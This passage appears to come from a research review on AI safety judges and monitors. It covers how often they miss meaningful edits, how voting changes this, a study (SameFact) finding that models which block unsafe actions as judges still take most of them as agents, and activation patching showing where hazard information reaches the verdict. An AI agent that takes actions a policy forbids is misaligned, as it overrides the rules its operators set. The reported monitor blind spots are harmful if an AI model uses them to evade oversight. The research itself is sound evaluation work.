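| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

Even the best judge missed more than two in five meaningful edits. The judges aren't matched exactly, because some gave such coarse scores that no cutoff came close to 90%. GLM-4.7-Flash had only two usable cutoffs, so part of its low sensitivity may come from its coarse scoring scale rather than a failure to notice the edit.

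All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, on average 38.3% of the time versus 26.2%. They responded to a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some", 44.5% of the time, but to a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time. A deletion leaves nothing on the page to draw attention to it. Missing safety equipment might be hard to notice in a picture for the same reason, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

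### What voting can and can't do

Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that combining several judges by vote, a common way to make them more reliable, need not make them more sensitive to meaningful edits. They prove that a judge can combine any rate of keeping its verdict after harmless edits with any rate of changing it after meaningful ones. The proof constructs a judge that flips its verdict at random, with one probability after harmless edits and another after meaningful edits. Because the two probabilities can be set independently, a high score on one requirement does not limit the score on the other.

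They conclude from this that a method that raises agreement has no predicted effect on sensitivity. They haven't tested this with actual ensembles, and the proof shows only that there is no guarantee. A vote's effect also depends on the voting rule. Suppose seven judges all accept the original claim, and each independently rejects the edited one at the average rates in the table.

| Rule for rejecting a claim | Rejects after a meaningful edit | Rejects after a harmless edit |
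|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| At least four of seven reject | 15.2% | 0.03% |
| At least two of seven reject | 70.9% | 5.3% |

A majority vote almost eliminates needless changes in judgment but halves sensitivity to meaningful edits, because most judges miss most of them. When only two judges need to reject, sensitivity more than doubles, with no more needless changes than a single judge makes.

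Real judges would gain much less because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much as 3.5 independent ones, even when unanimous. If all seven judges overlook a deleted "may", no voting rule can correct the error.

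### Applying the result to safety judges

The seven judges graded scientific claims, so their 31.9% is not an estimate of how often a safety judge notices a hazard. The proof applies to any judge, but measuring the rates for safety judges requires safety tests.

Such tests give mixed results even for harmless edits. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording the English text changed guard models' verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points more than their ordinary noise. But the wording of a judge's instructions can strongly affect its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 prompts with one judge, which called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Most of that range remained when the prompts differed only in surface wording.

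Voting may help with this kind of instability. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave safety judges equivalent versions of the same policy. When at least one of two judges changed its verdict, both did less than a fifth of the time. A majority vote would therefore remove many needless changes, although this result doesn't show how the judges would respond to a real change in policy.

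### The same fact in a verdict and in an action

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested sensitivity to safety facts. It used 300 pairs of situations in which a software agent is about to publish code, send data or grant someone access. The two situations in each pair differ in one fact. For example, the task and the proposed upload are the same in both, but a policy permits the upload in one and forbids it in the other.

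The researchers presented each situation in three ways. In the verdict version, the model had to answer "allow" or "block". In the checkpoint version, it had to choose between taking the exact proposed action and stopping, and the prompt said that this was only a decision and that nothing would follow. In the third version, the model continued its work and could take the proposed action, take a different one or stop. They recorded its choice without carrying it out.

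The effect of the changed fact on the verdict is

*P(block | unsafe) − P(block | safe).*

For actions, the score is the probability that the model takes the proposed action when it is safe minus the probability that it takes the action when it is unsafe. A model that always responded correctly would score 100 points on each measure.

| Model | Effect on verdict | Effect at checkpoint | Effect on next action | Blocked unsafe action in verdict | Took unsafe action |
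|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 72.5% | 59.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 | 59.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 56.0% | 74.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.9% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 | 53.3% | 89.2% |

Every model responded less to the fact when choosing an action than when giving a verdict. GLM had the largest gap. It blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but took 98.3% of them when choosing what to do. A separate safety check by the same model would have stopped more than half of those actions. No model blocked more than 2% of the safe actions in its verdicts, so overcaution doesn't explain the low scores.

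The size of the drop depended on the kind of fact. Changing an explicit rule moved DeepSeek's verdict by 88.3 points but its next action by only 5.8. The same kind of change moved Mistral's verdict by 86.7 points and its next action by 78.7. A designer therefore can't estimate how a model will act by subtracting a fixed amount from its score as a judge.

The question itself is probably part of the explanation. The verdict prompts asked about safety, whereas the next-action prompt asked the model to continue the workflow. In a further experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues separately varied how the decision was framed and which actions were available. The checkpoint framing raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Restricting the choice to the proposed action or stopping helped some models and hurt others, even though the models chose an alternative action in only 111 of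 43,200 trials.

Some of the missed hazards may be debatable. Two annotators checked 120 pairs, and both accepted 105 on every criterion. The criterion they doubted most was whether the unsafe version entailed a violation, and both accepted 107 pairs on it. Unclear pairs could explain why no verdict score comes near 100, but not why the same pairs affected actions so much less than verdicts.

The six models tested here scored 53 to 73 points on the verdict, while models tested on SafetyPairs scored 16 to 46 on the comparable measure (pairs fully right minus pairs fully wrong). The two tests used different models and policies, but the gap is consistent with the earlier finding that models judge laboratory hazards better from a written description than from a picture.

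*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a test in which an image editor adds one hazard to each of 66 driving scenes. One score records whether the model's stated reasoning identifies the hazard, and another records whether its planned path changes sensibly, for example by braking. A model that correctly describes a pedestrian but plans to keep going would pass only on the first score.

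### Where a change comes to affect the verdict

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues examined the internal processing of three VLMs as they judged the pairs in SSU-Bench. A VLM converts each piece of text and each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, called a state. A series of layers then updates these states, and the model's answer comes from the state at the last input position.

The method, activation patching, has four steps:

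1. Run the model on the safe and unsafe versions of a pair and save all the states.
2. Run the unsafe version again, but replace the state at one position and layer with the saved state from the safe version.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Measure how far the verdict moves toward "safe".

The measure is

*recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe),*

where each P is the probability that the model gives to "safe". With made-up numbers, if the model gives 0.9 for the safe version and 0.1 for the unsafe one, and the patch raises 0.1 to 0.7, recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

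In the early layers, replacing the states for the changed word or the edited part of the picture had a large effect, and replacing the last state had almost none. In deeper layers, this reversed. The researchers define the handoff layer as the first layer where replacing the last state gives an average recovery above 50%. In the three models, it lies between about 50% and 70% of the way through the network. The switch can be abrupt. With edited pictures, recovery in Gemma-3-12B rose from 39% to 90% between one layer and the next.

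The late state also contains something common to different hazards. The researchers averaged the difference between the safe and unsafe states over all the other pairs and added the result to the tested pair's last state. In the late layers, this changed the verdict about as well as using the pair's own safe state did.

They then used the same kind of average difference to score unaltered scenes. The next table shows how well the scores for picture pairs ranked the scenes. A value of 1 means every "safe" scene scored above every "unsafe" one, and guessing would give 0.5.

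| Model | Layers | Handoff layer, edited text | Handoff layer, edited pictures | Ranking by the model's own verdict | Ranking by the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 0.995 | 0.78 |

The ranking by the model's verdict is from the handoff layer, and the ranking by the correct label is from the last layer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built the scores from the correct labels, but the scores matched the models' verdicts better, including the wrong ones. A monitor using this signal could predict that a model was about to call a dangerous scene safe, but couldn't detect that this was a mistake. A correct judgment might still exist elsewhere in the network, but the experiment didn't test this.

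The patching results also come only from pairs that the model had judged correctly, because recovery means little unless the two verdicts differ in the right direction. That left 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 picture pairs for the three models. The results therefore show roughly where a hazard affects the verdict in correctly judged pairs, but not where the information gets lost in the others. A successful patch shows that a state can change the verdict, but the verdict may also depend on other states.

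### What a finite set of edits can establish

The four studies measure different things, so a good result in one can't stand in for a result in another.

| Experiment | What the edits change | Correct response | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored circles | The color of a marker | No change | Refusals and stated hazards |
| Scientific claims | The style or the meaning of a claim | No change for style, a change for meaning | Verdicts at a chosen threshold |
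| One safety fact | Whether a proposed action is safe | A change | Verdicts and next actions |
| Activation patching | One word or part of a picture | A change | Verdicts and internal states |

Only Chen, Chen and colleagues tested both requirements at a controlled threshold, but their study wasn't about safety. A safety version of their test would need examples like those in GuardianBench and JudiBench, which cross scenes with instructions.

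Counterfactual invariance applies to every scene, so a single needless change of verdict violates it. Average rates can hide many such changes. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 28 of 67 unsafe tasks with white circles and 49 with red ones. At least 21 of its decisions must therefore have changed with the color, but the number could be as high as 57 if it refused 18 of the tasks only when the circle was white. Reporting how many decisions changed would remove this uncertainty.

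A classifier that passes every test can still fail in use. If it handles all 300 pairs in a test correctly, and those pairs are a random sample of the edits that occur in use, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of such edits. With 60 pairs, the limit is about 5%. A monitor with a 1% failure rate would miss about 10 of every 1,000 hazards.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from the same collection, and the ranking of the models changed from set to set. The difference between 28 and 49 refusals is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the difference between 13 and 19 hazards named.

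Test edits are rarely a random sample. The 300 pairs in *SameFact* come from 43 families of templates, so they are less varied than 300 independent pairs would be. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they resampled whole families or left one out, which is good evidence that no single template produced the result. These checks can't show whether the conclusions hold for kinds of situation that no template describes.

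The average score also depends on the mix of edits. When Gemma chose its next action, changing an explicit rule moved its choice by 54.7 points, but changing the consequences of the action moved it by only 3.1 points. A test made entirely of rule changes would therefore have made Gemma look far more responsive than a test made entirely of changed consequences. Designers should report results for each kind of edit separately and give the most weight to the kinds that are common or dangerous where the classifier will be used.
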